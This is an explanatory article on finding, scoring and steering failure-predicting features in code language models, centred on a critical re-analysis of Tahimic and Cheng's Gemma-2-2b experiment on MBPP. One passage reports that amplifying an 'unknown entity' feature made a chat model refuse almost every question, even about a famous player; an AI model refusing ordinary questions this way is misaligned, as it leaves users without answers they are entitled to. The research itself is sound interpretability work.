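# Using failure-predicting features to reduce errors in code models

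## How a feature in a code model is found, read and changed

A failure-predicting feature is a direction in the activations of a code-writing language model whose strength predicts that the model's program will fail. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what these numbers represent, have found failure-predicting directions in several models. A developer could use such a direction to flag programs for checking, which requires only that it correlate reliably with failure. An engineer could also strengthen or weaken the direction while the model writes, in the hope of fewer failures. For that to work, the direction must help cause the errors, and changing it must not ruin programs that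 would have worked.

### From prompt to test result

A language model writes a program one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, picks one and appends it. If it always picks the top-scoring token, a setting called temperature 0, the same prompt gives the same program every time. Experimenters like this setting because any difference after an intervention is then due to the intervention rather than chance.

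*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) describes an experiment in which one task for Google's Gemma 2 model was to write a function, `char_frequency`, that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Each prompt contains a description, three tests and a comment line that opens the solution. A test for this task might check that `char_frequency("aab")` returns 2 for "a" and 1 for "b". The model's own answer was the single line `return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`, which runs without an error but incorrectly gives each character a count of zero. A correct version loops over the string and adds one to a character's count each time it appears.

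A program is labeled "pass" if it passes every test and "fail" otherwise. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the model's single answer passes. Labeling programs this way requires no human judge, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

### The residual stream

Code models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as sharing a residual stream, a running vector at each token. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, does its computation and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into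 scores for the next token. Because all layers communicate through the stream, it is a natural place both to read and to intervene. A vector that a researcher adds enters the sum just as a layer's output does.

A single neuron is a poor unit to read. One neuron in a small language model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and the directions are almost at right angles. They trained tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other,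 so one active feature looked like slight activity in others. This geometry also complicates steering, because a push along one direction shifts the reading of every feature that is not exactly perpendicular to it.

### Finding a direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. It works in two steps:

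f = J(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder, matrix E with offset b, produces one number per feature, to which the SAE applies a threshold J. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses a version called JumpReLU, which keeps a number if it exceeds that feature's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder D multiplies each remaining number by the feature's direction, a column of D, and adds up the products and an offset c to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ for every non-zero number in f. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once.

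The smallest SAEs in the collection have about 16,400 features for a single layer. Those in its successor, built for the newer Gemma 3 models, have up to about a million (*Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Other SAE designs differ mainly in the threshold. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE that keeps only the k largest numbers, and feeds the result to a classifier that marks risky lines of code.

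SAE training uses no pass or fail labels, so it doesn't show what each feature represents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which need not be exhaustive, so there may be no feature for "this program will fail". Researchers therefore use labelled examples to search for relevant features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran buggy Java functions and their patched versions through two models, averaged how much each feature's activity differed within a pair, and kept the features with the largest differences.

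A linear probe starts from the labels instead. The researcher collects activation vectors from many tasks, each marked pass or fail, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out high for the failures and low for the passes. The vector w is the direction. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, fitted such a probe to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 444 programming problems. The input was one vector of 2,560 numbers per problem, which Di Cicco took at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. With that many numbers and so few examples a probe can find patterns in noise. Di Cicco scored it only on problems left out of the fitting. Another check, which *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies, is to shuffle the labels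 at random and train the probe again. It should then do no better than guessing.

The difference of means needs no fitting at all:

d = (mean of x over passing programs) − (mean of x over failing programs)

For `char_frequency` and its neighbours, d would be the average state before a success minus the average state before a failure. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this a widely used way to get steering directions. It may also work better here than a probe. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) tested both on code with security flaws, and the probe's weight vector was the worse steering direction for every class of flaw. One plausible reason is that a probe's weights need only separate the two groups. The probe can give weight to numbers in the state that help by cancelling noise, and changing those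 numbers need not move the state from one group to the other.

### Steering and suppression

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates:

x' = x + αd

The size of α sets the strength of steering, and its sign sets the direction. To reduce errors, α must be positive for a direction that points toward passing and negative for a feature that predicts failure. Values of α from different papers are comparable only if they use the same units. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* scales its activations so that α is measured in standard deviations, and tries values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. In other work, α multiplies a unit-length vector in raw activation units, and a sensible value can be far larger.

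Suppression can mean steering with a negative α, or it can mean removing the direction altogether. For removal one first scales d to length one, u = d/‖d‖, and then subtracts the part of x that lies along u, a formula that *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies at every token and every layer:

x' = x − (u·x)u

For example, let x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 changes x to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5. Removal changes the original x to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to 0. Removal leaves a reading of 0 for any x, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can make the reading negative. Removal also gives the same result for u and −u, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out, so a researcher cannot improve the result by trying both signs and reporting the better one.

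A researcher can also make the removal permanent by replacing every weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W' = W − u(uᵀW), so that no layer can write along u. Tahimic and Cheng use both permanent removal and steering.

### Scoring a predictor

Suppose a model has answered ten tasks and a feature's activity before each answer was as follows. Program 2 is the faulty `char_frequency`.

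| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Seven programs fail and three pass. An alarm set to an activity of 4 or more flags the first six, and five of those fail. Precision is the share of flagged programs that fail, here 5/6 or 0.83. Recall is the share of failing programs that the alarm flags, here 5/7 or 0.71. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.77.

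An alarm that flags everything has a precision of 7/10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. This F1 is higher than the feature's, even though the alarm carries no information. F1 depends heavily on how common failure is, so an F1 score is close to meaningless without the base rate. Melo and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 0.89 on one set of Java bugs, but their best score on another set was 0.67. Half of their functions are buggy, so flagging every function would also score about 0.67.

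AUROC (also called AUC) avoids this problem because flagging every program scores 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing program has a higher activity than a randomly chosen passing one. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the failing program has the higher activity in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62.

Di Cicco's probe reached 0.88 on this measure. Prompt length alone reached 0.66, since longer problems tend to be harder. The probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, so its signal is more than length. The signal could still be difficulty, because the problems ranged from easy to hard and a probe that detected only difficulty would also score well.

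### Scoring a lever

Suppose steering the model on the same ten tasks fixes `char_frequency` and one other failing program but breaks one of the three passing programs. The fix rate is the share of previously failing programs that now pass, here 2/7 or 29%. The break rate is the share of previously passing programs that now fail, here 1/3 or 33%. These are also called the correction rate and the corruption rate.

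The fix rate alone would hide the broken program. Comparing the two percentages directly misleads as well, because they are shares of different groups. Here the break rate is higher and yet the model went from three passes to four. If p is the pass rate before steering, f the fix rate and b the break rate, then

new pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

and steering helps only when (1 − p)f is larger than pb. A model that passes 30% of tasks gains as long as the fix rate is more than 0.43 times the break rate. A model that passes 80% needs a fix rate more than four times the break rate. With the rates from the example, that stronger model would drop from 80% to 59%. The better a model already is, the more a lever has to spare its working programs, which is one argument for gated steering, that is, steering only when a predictor expects failure.

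### Three separate claims

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that the feature predicts failure, that changing it changes the model's output, and that changing it can reduce failure.

To test whether a feature predicts failure, a researcher measures its AUROC on tasks that were not used to choose the feature and compares it with the AUROC of simple predictors such as prompt length. This test does not require intervening on the feature.

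To show that a feature affects the output, a researcher has to change it and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along an unrelated direction, since any large enough change will disturb a model. *Nine Emotion Centroids* gives an example from outside programming. Removing a direction linked to positive and negative feeling made three language models worse at classifying sentiment, and removing random directions did not. The paper claims only that the direction matters while the model runs, not that it has found the mechanism. The effect of removing a direction can also be purely destructive. If removing one breaks `char_frequency`, the model may need that direction to write any Python.

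A reduction in overall failures is the hardest result to show, and finding a feature that predicts failures does not guarantee it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that errors on a clinical task could be detected almost perfectly from the model's internals, but steering at standard strength produced no net gain. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, on factual hallucination, steering along the directions that detected errors corrected none of them. Neither result concerns code, where the outcome could differ. Showing a reduction in a code model requires a higher pass rate on new tasks, counting both the tasks that steering fixes and those it breaks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also asks for a comparison with ordinary methods, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. If adding "count each character" to the prompt repairs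 `char_frequency` as often as steering does, there is little reason to change the model's internals.

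## The experiment that raised the question

In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng of De La Salle University in Manila searched one small model for features that predict whether its programs will pass, and for features that change whether they do. They concluded that some features reliably predict errors, and that steering fixes a few errors but breaks a larger share of the working programs. Their paper gives enough numbers to check both conclusions by hand. The steering result holds for these tasks, but the features predict errors much less reliably than the headline score suggests.

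### Tasks and data splits

The experiment used the base version of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of about 1,000 short exercises. One of them asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid, and its three tests call a function `min_cost` on particular grids. Each prompt ends with the comment `# Solution:` to cue the model to start writing code, because a base model only continues text.

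The three tests in the prompt are also the tests that grade the answer. They contain the name of the function the model must define, which the description leaves out.

Tahimic and Cheng used half of the tasks to choose features, 10% to set the alarm threshold and the steering strength, and the remaining 40% to measure results. They ran the model at temperature 0 to label each task as a pass or a fail.

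### Four features, chosen in two ways

Most of the method comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which looked for features that indicate whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. The paper found one feature that is active on real basketball players, films, songs and cities, and another that is active on invented ones. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the model, it refused almost every question about unknown entities and even refused to answer about a famous player. Tahimic and Cheng asked whether there are similar features for correct and incorrect programs.

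For each task, they read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and passed it through the Gemma Scope SAEs. They discarded every feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens in a sample of general text, because such a feature probably represents something common to all language. They then ranked the remaining features by two scores.

For predicting failure they used a t-statistic:

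t = (m_fail − m_pass) / √(s_fail²/n_fail + s_pass²/n_pass)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activity in each group, and n is the number of tasks in the group. The score is high when the feature is clearly stronger before failures than before passes. Swapping the two groups gives the score for predicting success. In the formula as printed, m and s cover only the tasks on which the feature is active, while n counts every task in the group. For a feature that is often inactive, this makes t larger than an ordinary t-statistic.

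For steering they used a separation score, which ignores strength and counts only how often a feature is active:

separation = (share of passing tasks with the feature active) − (share of failing tasks with it active)

The aim was to find a feature that was active for failures and inactive for passes, or the reverse, so that adjusting it would correct failures without affecting passes. Searches over all 26 layers produced four different features.

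| Feature | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fail predictor | 19 | t = 5.680 |
| Pass predictor | 16 | t = 5.086 |
| Pass-steering feature | 16 | separation = 0.221 |
| Fail-steering feature | 25 | separation = 0.201 |

The separation scores are low for switches. A feature that is active on 60% of passing tasks and 38% of failing ones would score 0.22. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found were active almost only on one group. They also had to work for players, films, songs and cities, because the ranking used each feature's worst score across the four types. Tahimic and Cheng did not similarly require their features to work across different kinds of programming task.

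The t-statistics need similar caution because the search covered about 426,000 candidates, with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. If every candidate were independent noise, the largest t-statistic would typically still fall between 4 and 5. Testing whether the chosen features carry a signal therefore requires tasks that were not used in the search.

The table also shows that Tahimic and Cheng never steered with their fail predictor or removed it. They steered with other features, chosen by a different score, so the study does not test whether the feature that predicts failure also controls it.

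### How well the fail predictor works

On the held-out tasks, the fail predictor had a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection, but the AUROC was only about 0.6.

The counts behind these figures explain the mismatch. The paper gives only percentages, but they fit one set of whole numbers: 388 tasks, of which the unmodified model failed 272 and passed 116. These counts give the reported pass rate of 29.9%, and every fix and break rate for the base model corresponds to a whole number of programs out of 272 or 116. A recall of 0.985 means the predictor flagged 268 of the 272 failures. A precision of 0.703 means it flagged about 381 programs in total, including 113 of the 116 that worked. It left seven programs unflagged, and four of those failed.

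If a share q of programs fail, an alarm that flags everything has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). With q = 272/388 this comes to 0.824, slightly more than the feature scored. The same calculation for the other predictors, again from the paper's pass rates, gives:

| Predictor | Reported F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Success, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |
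| Failure, instruction-tuned model | 0.772 | 0.762 |

A threshold search can easily end up flagging every case. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets the best expected F1 by labeling every case positive. It adds that the resulting score is close to 1 when positives are common. If Tahimic and Cheng set their threshold by F1, a weak predictor would tend to flag everything.

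Base rates also account for the gap between the F1 scores, which are 0.821 for failure and 0.504 for success. Failures are more than twice as common as passes, so any predictor of failure gets a higher F1, and both features have an AUROC of about 0.6. This undercuts one of Tahimic and Cheng's main interpretations, that the gap is evidence that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

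At the chosen thresholds, the pass predictor is more informative than the fail predictor. Its recall of 0.828 and precision of 0.362 imply that it marked 265 programs as likely passes, of which 96 passed. Of the 123 programs it did not mark, 103 failed. A developer who checked only those 123 would find errors in 84% of them, compared with 70% of the programs that the fail predictor flags. However, those 123 programs include only 38% of all failures.

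Tahimic and Cheng also raised the temperature, which makes the model choose its tokens more randomly. The fail predictor's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 at a temperature of 1.4, which they read as evidence that errors stay detectable. But more random sampling also produces more broken programs, and flagging every program as a failure would score 0.986 if about 97% of them failed.

The AUROC is the better measure of how well the feature predicts failure. With 272 failures and 116 passes, random guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases, so a value near 0.6 is probably a real but weak signal. In Di Cicco's experiment with another model and other problems, prompt length alone had a higher AUROC.

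It is unclear what the feature represents. Tahimic and Cheng describe it as a detector of irregularities in faulty code, based on the tokens it makes more likely, with "None" and "none" at the top. But those tokens show how the feature affects the output, not what input activates it. Also, at the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any code that could be faulty. Neuronpedia, a public website that documents the features of many SAEs, automatically labels this one "structural elements or formatting cues in text" and lists it as active on 0.4% of tokens in ordinary text. Yet the feature must have been active at the end of nearly every MBPP prompt to flag 381 of them. All these prompts end with the same comment line, so much of its activity may be a response to the template.

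### What steering fixed and broke

For the main steering test, Tahimic and Cheng added the pass-steering feature to the residual stream. They chose its strength, α, by trying values in steps of ten on the calibration tasks and then narrowing the range. They kept α = 29, which had the highest fix rate. The search did not count broken programs against a strength, so they did not tune α to keep the reported break rate low. The search also used little data. The calibration set holds about 100 tasks, about 70 of which fail, so a 4% fix rate is about three programs.

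The push was light compared with earlier work. In the same family of models, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, which they put at about twice the length of the residual stream vector. On that scale, a strength of 29 is about a tenth of the vector's length, although the length differs from layer to layer.

Steering fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. Tahimic and Cheng point out that the break rate is nearly four times the fix rate. The counts are closer, with 11 programs fixed and 17 broken, because more programs failed than passed before steering. The number of passing programs fell from 116 to 110, and the pass rate from 29.9% to 28.4%.

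A loss of six programs could easily be chance. Steering changed the outcome of 28 tasks, fixing 11 programs and breaking 17. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time (two-sided sign test). The results therefore do not show that steering made the model worse overall, and they provide no evidence that steering improved it.

In one of the 11 repairs, `char_frequency`, the model replaced its one-line answer with a loop that counts each character. Tahimic and Cheng find this puzzling because the pass-steering feature makes spaces, tabs and comments more likely, yet the repair changed the algorithm. They conclude that intervening on a feature reveals more about it than listing the tokens it promotes. But the two observations may be compatible. A push toward indentation makes a one-line answer less likely, and once the model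 has begun a longer function, it may well write the loop that the task needs. In that case, the feature would have fixed the program by changing its layout, without representing correctness at all.

Tahimic and Cheng steered with the fail-steering feature to try to break programs, as a check that the feature represents failure. They searched for a steering strength that broke many programs while keeping the output similar to the original text, which gave α = 287. At this strength, the model's output filled up with the digit 8. For example, a function that had correctly returned the volume of a sphere became a string of eights. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens "8", "eight" and "Eighth", which Neuronpedia also lists. Because the feature is in the last of the model's 26 layers, no later layer can transform it, so steering with it changes the next-token scores almost directly. Tahimic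 and Cheng accept that their separation score failed to find a feature for incorrect code.

### Why a comparison with zero proves little

Tahimic and Cheng report p < 0.001 for the 4.04% fix rate. They set the baseline for one of their two comparisons at 0%, reasoning that an unsteered model at temperature 0 writes the same program again. A single fix would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the true rate is exactly zero, so this comparison confirms that steering changed some outcomes but cannot show that the feature is related to correctness.

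Even the zero is an assumption, since differences in software can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reran its model at α = 0 to measure this drift.

A more useful baseline is the number of failing programs that would pass after any disturbance of the same size. The program a model writes at temperature 0 is only one of many it might have written, and for some tasks another would have passed, so an arbitrary disturbance can have the effect of a second attempt. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions produced modest gains on three tasks, including a general-knowledge exam.

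Tahimic and Cheng included a control of this kind, a feature that is equally common before passes and failures, and pushed it with the same α. But they used only one such feature, from layer 1, while the pass-steering feature comes from layer 16. A push at layer 1 passes through 15 more layers before it reaches layer 16, and the same α may be a different fraction of the vector at each depth. Ferrando and colleagues averaged over ten random features at the same layer and strength as the feature they were testing. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions, each scaled to the length of the steering vector. A researcher needs several controls to see how much the effect of an arbitrary push varies.

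The study's weight-removal experiment gives a rough idea of what an arbitrary disturbance can do. Tahimic and Cheng permanently removed the control feature, which is unrelated to correctness, from the model's weights. This fixed 15 of the 272 failing programs (5.5%) and broke 22 of the passing ones (19.0%). It repaired more programs than steering did, and its net loss was seven programs, compared with six for steering. Removing a feature and pushing one are different operations, so this doesn't prove that the steering effect is unspecific. It does show that a change unrelated to correctness can repair a few failing programs.

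### Net change and the break-even pass rate

Subtracting the old pass rate p from the formula for the new one gives the net effect of a fix rate f and a break rate b:

net change = (1 − p)f − pb

The two terms are equal when f = p(f + b), so the break-even pass rate is

p* = f / (f + b)

A model gains from steering if its pass rate is below p* and loses if its pass rate is above p*. The paper does not include this calculation, but its rates give p* = 0.0404 / (0.0404 + 0.1466), or about 22%. Gemma-2-2b's pass rate is above that, at 29.9%. The next table applies the same two rates to models with different pass rates and gives the results in percentage points of all tasks.

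| Pass rate before steering | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.5 | +2.2 |
| 21.6% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 4.4 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 7.3 | −5.3 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 13.2 | −12.8 |

A model that already passes 90% of tasks has few failures left to fix, while the 14.66% break rate applies to nearly every task. Its pass rate would fall to about 77%.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast for stronger models. A better model's fix and break rates would probably differ, because its remaining failures are likely to be harder to repair and a push may be less likely to break its working programs. The break-even point is also uncertain, because it is based on 28 changed programs. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 12% to 36%, which includes Gemma's actual pass rate and so agrees with the sign test.

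To avoid breaking so many programs, Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the fail predictor signals an error. At their threshold, though, this would exempt only seven of the 388 programs from steering.

### Removing features from the weights

The clearest result that Tahimic and Cheng report comes from removing features permanently from the weights. Converted to programs, the results were:

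| Feature removed | Failing programs fixed (of 272) | Passing programs broken (of 116) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-steering feature | not reported | 97 (83.6%) |
| Fail-steering feature | 6 (2.2%) | not reported |
| Control feature | 15 (5.5%) | 22 (19.0%) |

Without the pass-steering feature, the model lost more than four-fifths of its working programs, compared with about one-fifth without the control feature. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference of 97 against 22, so the model depends on the pass-steering direction much more than on the control direction when it writes working programs. Controls from layer 16, the same layer as the pass-steering feature, would make the comparison stronger.

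With the direction removed, the model wrote comments or nothing at all in place of functions. Some of the comments were relevant to the task, from which Tahimic and Cheng infer that the model still had the knowledge but could no longer turn it into executable code. This suggests that the model needs the direction to write Python functions in general, which fits with the spaces and tabs among the tokens it promotes. If the direction separated correct from incorrect programs, removing it would leave the model able to write code, but more of that code would be wrong. The large effect of removal is also no reason to expect that strengthening the feature would help. In the steering test, extra activity broke more programs than it fixed.

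If the fail-steering feature contributed to errors, removing it should have reduced them. Removing it fixed six programs, fewer than half as many as removing the control. Tahimic and Cheng again attribute this to the selection method. The feature promotes the number eight, so there was little reason to expect a benefit from removing it. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a true failure feature, if the model has one, would be worth removing.

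### Attention to the tests

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changes attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens into the current one. They compared the shares of attention going to the problem description, the tests and the closing comment line. Steering with the pass-steering feature raised the share for the tests by 14.6 percentage points, and steering with the fail-steering feature lowered it by 12.7. The share for the description fell by less than eight points in both cases.

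They conclude from this that successful code generation depends on attention to the tests, and they advise users to put concrete examples before detailed descriptions. The measurements are weak evidence for that advice because they compare steered runs with unsteered ones, not programs that passed with programs that failed. The steering that increased attention to the tests broke more programs than it fixed. The opposite result comes from steering ten times as strong, in another layer, that reduced the output to eights. The tests may well matter, since they contain the function's name and examples of its arguments, but to find out, one would vary the prompt and count the programs that pass.

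### The instruction-tuned model

In a final experiment, Tahimic and Cheng applied the same features, at the same strength, to the version of Gemma-2-2b that Google had trained to follow instructions. This version passed 38.4% of the tasks. The fail predictor's F1 was 0.772, about 0.01 above the score for flagging everything. Steering with the pass-steering feature fixed 7 of 239 failing programs (2.93%). Tahimic and Cheng conclude that instruction tuning preserves the mechanisms that the base model learned, but the seven repairs, measured against the same zero baseline, could also be the effect of an arbitrary disturbance.

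They give no break rate for this model, so the net effect is unknown. Steering would have reduced the pass rate if it broke more than 7 of the 149 working programs (4.7%). At the base model's break rate, it would have broken about 22.

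## The case that such features can be levers

Tahimic and Cheng steered one small model with a feature that only weakly separated passing from failing tasks, and they chose the steering strength without counting the programs it broke. Researchers who think steering can work may reply that a better direction, strength or timing would improve the result. In their view, a code model has an internal direction for correctness, and pushing the model along it raises the pass rate, while pushing the other way lowers it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model doesn't need retraining. An engineer can also examine what the direction represents and stop steering at any time.

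Simple directions do control other properties of generated code. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that difference-of-means vectors, each added at a single layer, changed which programming language or library three code models used. Steering sometimes overrode an explicit instruction in the prompt, though stronger steering could degrade the output. But a preference for one library is easier to change than correctness. The model can already use either library, and the same preference suits many tasks, whereas the fix for a wrong program depends on the error.

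There is also evidence that models represent correctness. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), earlier work found a direction that distinguished correct from incorrect programs more accurately than the model's own confidence. But that work paired each reference solution with a model's independent failed attempt. The two could differ in algorithm, structure or variable names, so the direction may partly represent what reference solutions look like. Making a model's programs look more like reference solutions would not necessarily make them work.

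The best-controlled steering result comes from question answering. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions and steered on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, the learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned one. Five other models showed the same pattern, with a gap of at least four points, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the effect. The result may not carry over to code, because a program is usually longer than an answer to a question and one wrong token can make it fail.

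### A correctness direction in two Qwen models

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has the largest reported gains for code. The researchers extracted one correctness direction from each of two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of code models, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream. They tested the models on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests per task.

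| Model | Pass rate with the direction added | Pass rate with it subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | up by as much as 15.6% | down by up to 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | up by as much as 11.0% | down by up to 11.7% |

The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that passes 60% of tasks, a gain of 15.6 points would raise the pass rate to 75.6%, while a relative gain of 15.6% would raise it to 69.4%.

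It also gives no break rate, so we don't know how many working programs the steering broke. The formula for the new pass rate still gives a minimum fix rate. At a starting pass rate of 60%, even the smaller, relative gain requires steering to fix at least 23% of the failing programs. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, steering broke 14.66% of the working programs and fixed 4% of the failing ones. At that break rate, steering would have to fix 45% of the failing programs to produce the gain reported here. Either these Qwen models respond to steering far more than Gemma-2-2b does, or something other than correctness accounts for part of the gain.

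Part of the gain may come from how the steering strength was chosen, which the abstract doesn't explain. "As much as" suggests the best of several settings, and if the researchers picked that setting on the same tasks that they report, luck would inflate the result, though probably only modestly. Suppose steering changed the outcome of 80 tasks out of 400, each equally likely to become a pass or a failure. The net change would have a standard deviation of about 9 tasks, or 2.2 points, and the best of ten independent settings would show a gain of about 3.4 points by chance, well short of 11.0 or 15.6. The gain could also come from steering helping the model present its code in the form that the grading software expects.

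The losses under subtraction are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any large change to the model's activations breaks programs, whereas gains of this size are harder to produce by accident.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, however, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) got no dependable improvement on MBPP+ when they steered a diffusion code model toward success. Such a model fills in a masked program over several steps. A defender of steering can answer that this is a different kind of model, and that a direction can separate passing programs from failing ones without being usable for steering.

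The workshop paper claims that separability is not enough to predict successful steering, and that the correctness axis also needs "geometric coherence". The abstract doesn't define the term, but one natural reading is that different groups of programs give roughly the same direction. A small example shows why that might matter. Suppose passing programs sit at (0, 0) in a two-number activation space, failures of one kind at (−2, 0) and equally many failures of another kind at (0, −2). The failures average (−1, −1), so the difference of means is d = (1, 1). Then d·x is 0 for every pass and −2 for every failure, which separates them perfectly. But adding d moves the two kinds of failure to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither reaches the passes. If all the failures had been at (−1, −1), adding d would have moved them to (0, 0).

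A lack of coherence may explain why some readable directions fail as levers, but coherence does not guarantee that a direction will work. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) found directions in a small arithmetic model that were readable and often stable, yet none consistently improved the model's answers. This is consistent with the workshop paper, which calls coherence necessary but not sufficient.

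### CorrSteer: choosing features by their effect

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) describes an automatic way to choose SAE features, set their strength and check that they help. Its eight benchmarks cover multiple-choice knowledge, social bias, short factual answers, refusal of harmful requests and school mathematics, but not code generation. The method would still apply to any task that a program can mark right or wrong, including writing code.

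The first step is to run the model on up to 4,000 tasks and record each feature's highest activity on any token of the answer. Tahimic and Cheng had instead read theirs at the end of the prompt. For each feature, Cho and colleagues then calculate the correlation between its activity z and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

r = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z) · Var(y))

In each layer, they take the feature with the highest positive correlation. They set its strength c to its average activity over the successful tasks, which avoids a search for a good value. For long answers, they average the activity over tokens instead of taking the maximum, because maximum values made steering unstable. While the model writes, they steer with the chosen features at every token, each at its own strength c.

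The last step tests causation by steering with each feature alone on a separate set of tasks and discarding any that doesn't raise accuracy above the unsteered model's. A feature that accompanies success without contributing to it should fail this test. The final steering uses all the surviving features together, a combination the test doesn't cover.

Only one variant, CorrSteer-P, includes the causal test. CorrSteer-S uses a single feature, and CorrSteer-A uses the top feature from every layer. The main comparison with fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) uses CorrSteer-A with Gemma-2 2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

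| Method | Accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.21% | – | – | – |
| CorrSteer-A | 55.48% | 697 | 182 | 0.21 |
| CorrSteer-P | 54.70% | 570 | 131 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.75% | 1,616 | 1,108 | 0.41 |

The side-effect ratio is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong:

side-effect ratio = spoiled / (spoiled + corrected)

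Unlike the break rate, this ratio counts only the answers that steering changed. A ratio below 0.5 means a net gain. Tahimic and Cheng's steering, which broke 17 programs and fixed 11, would have a ratio of 0.61. Fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers as CorrSteer-A for nearly the same net gain (508 answers for fine-tuning and 515 for CorrSteer-A). This gives CorrSteer-A an advantage for an engineer who wants to leave working behaviour alone.

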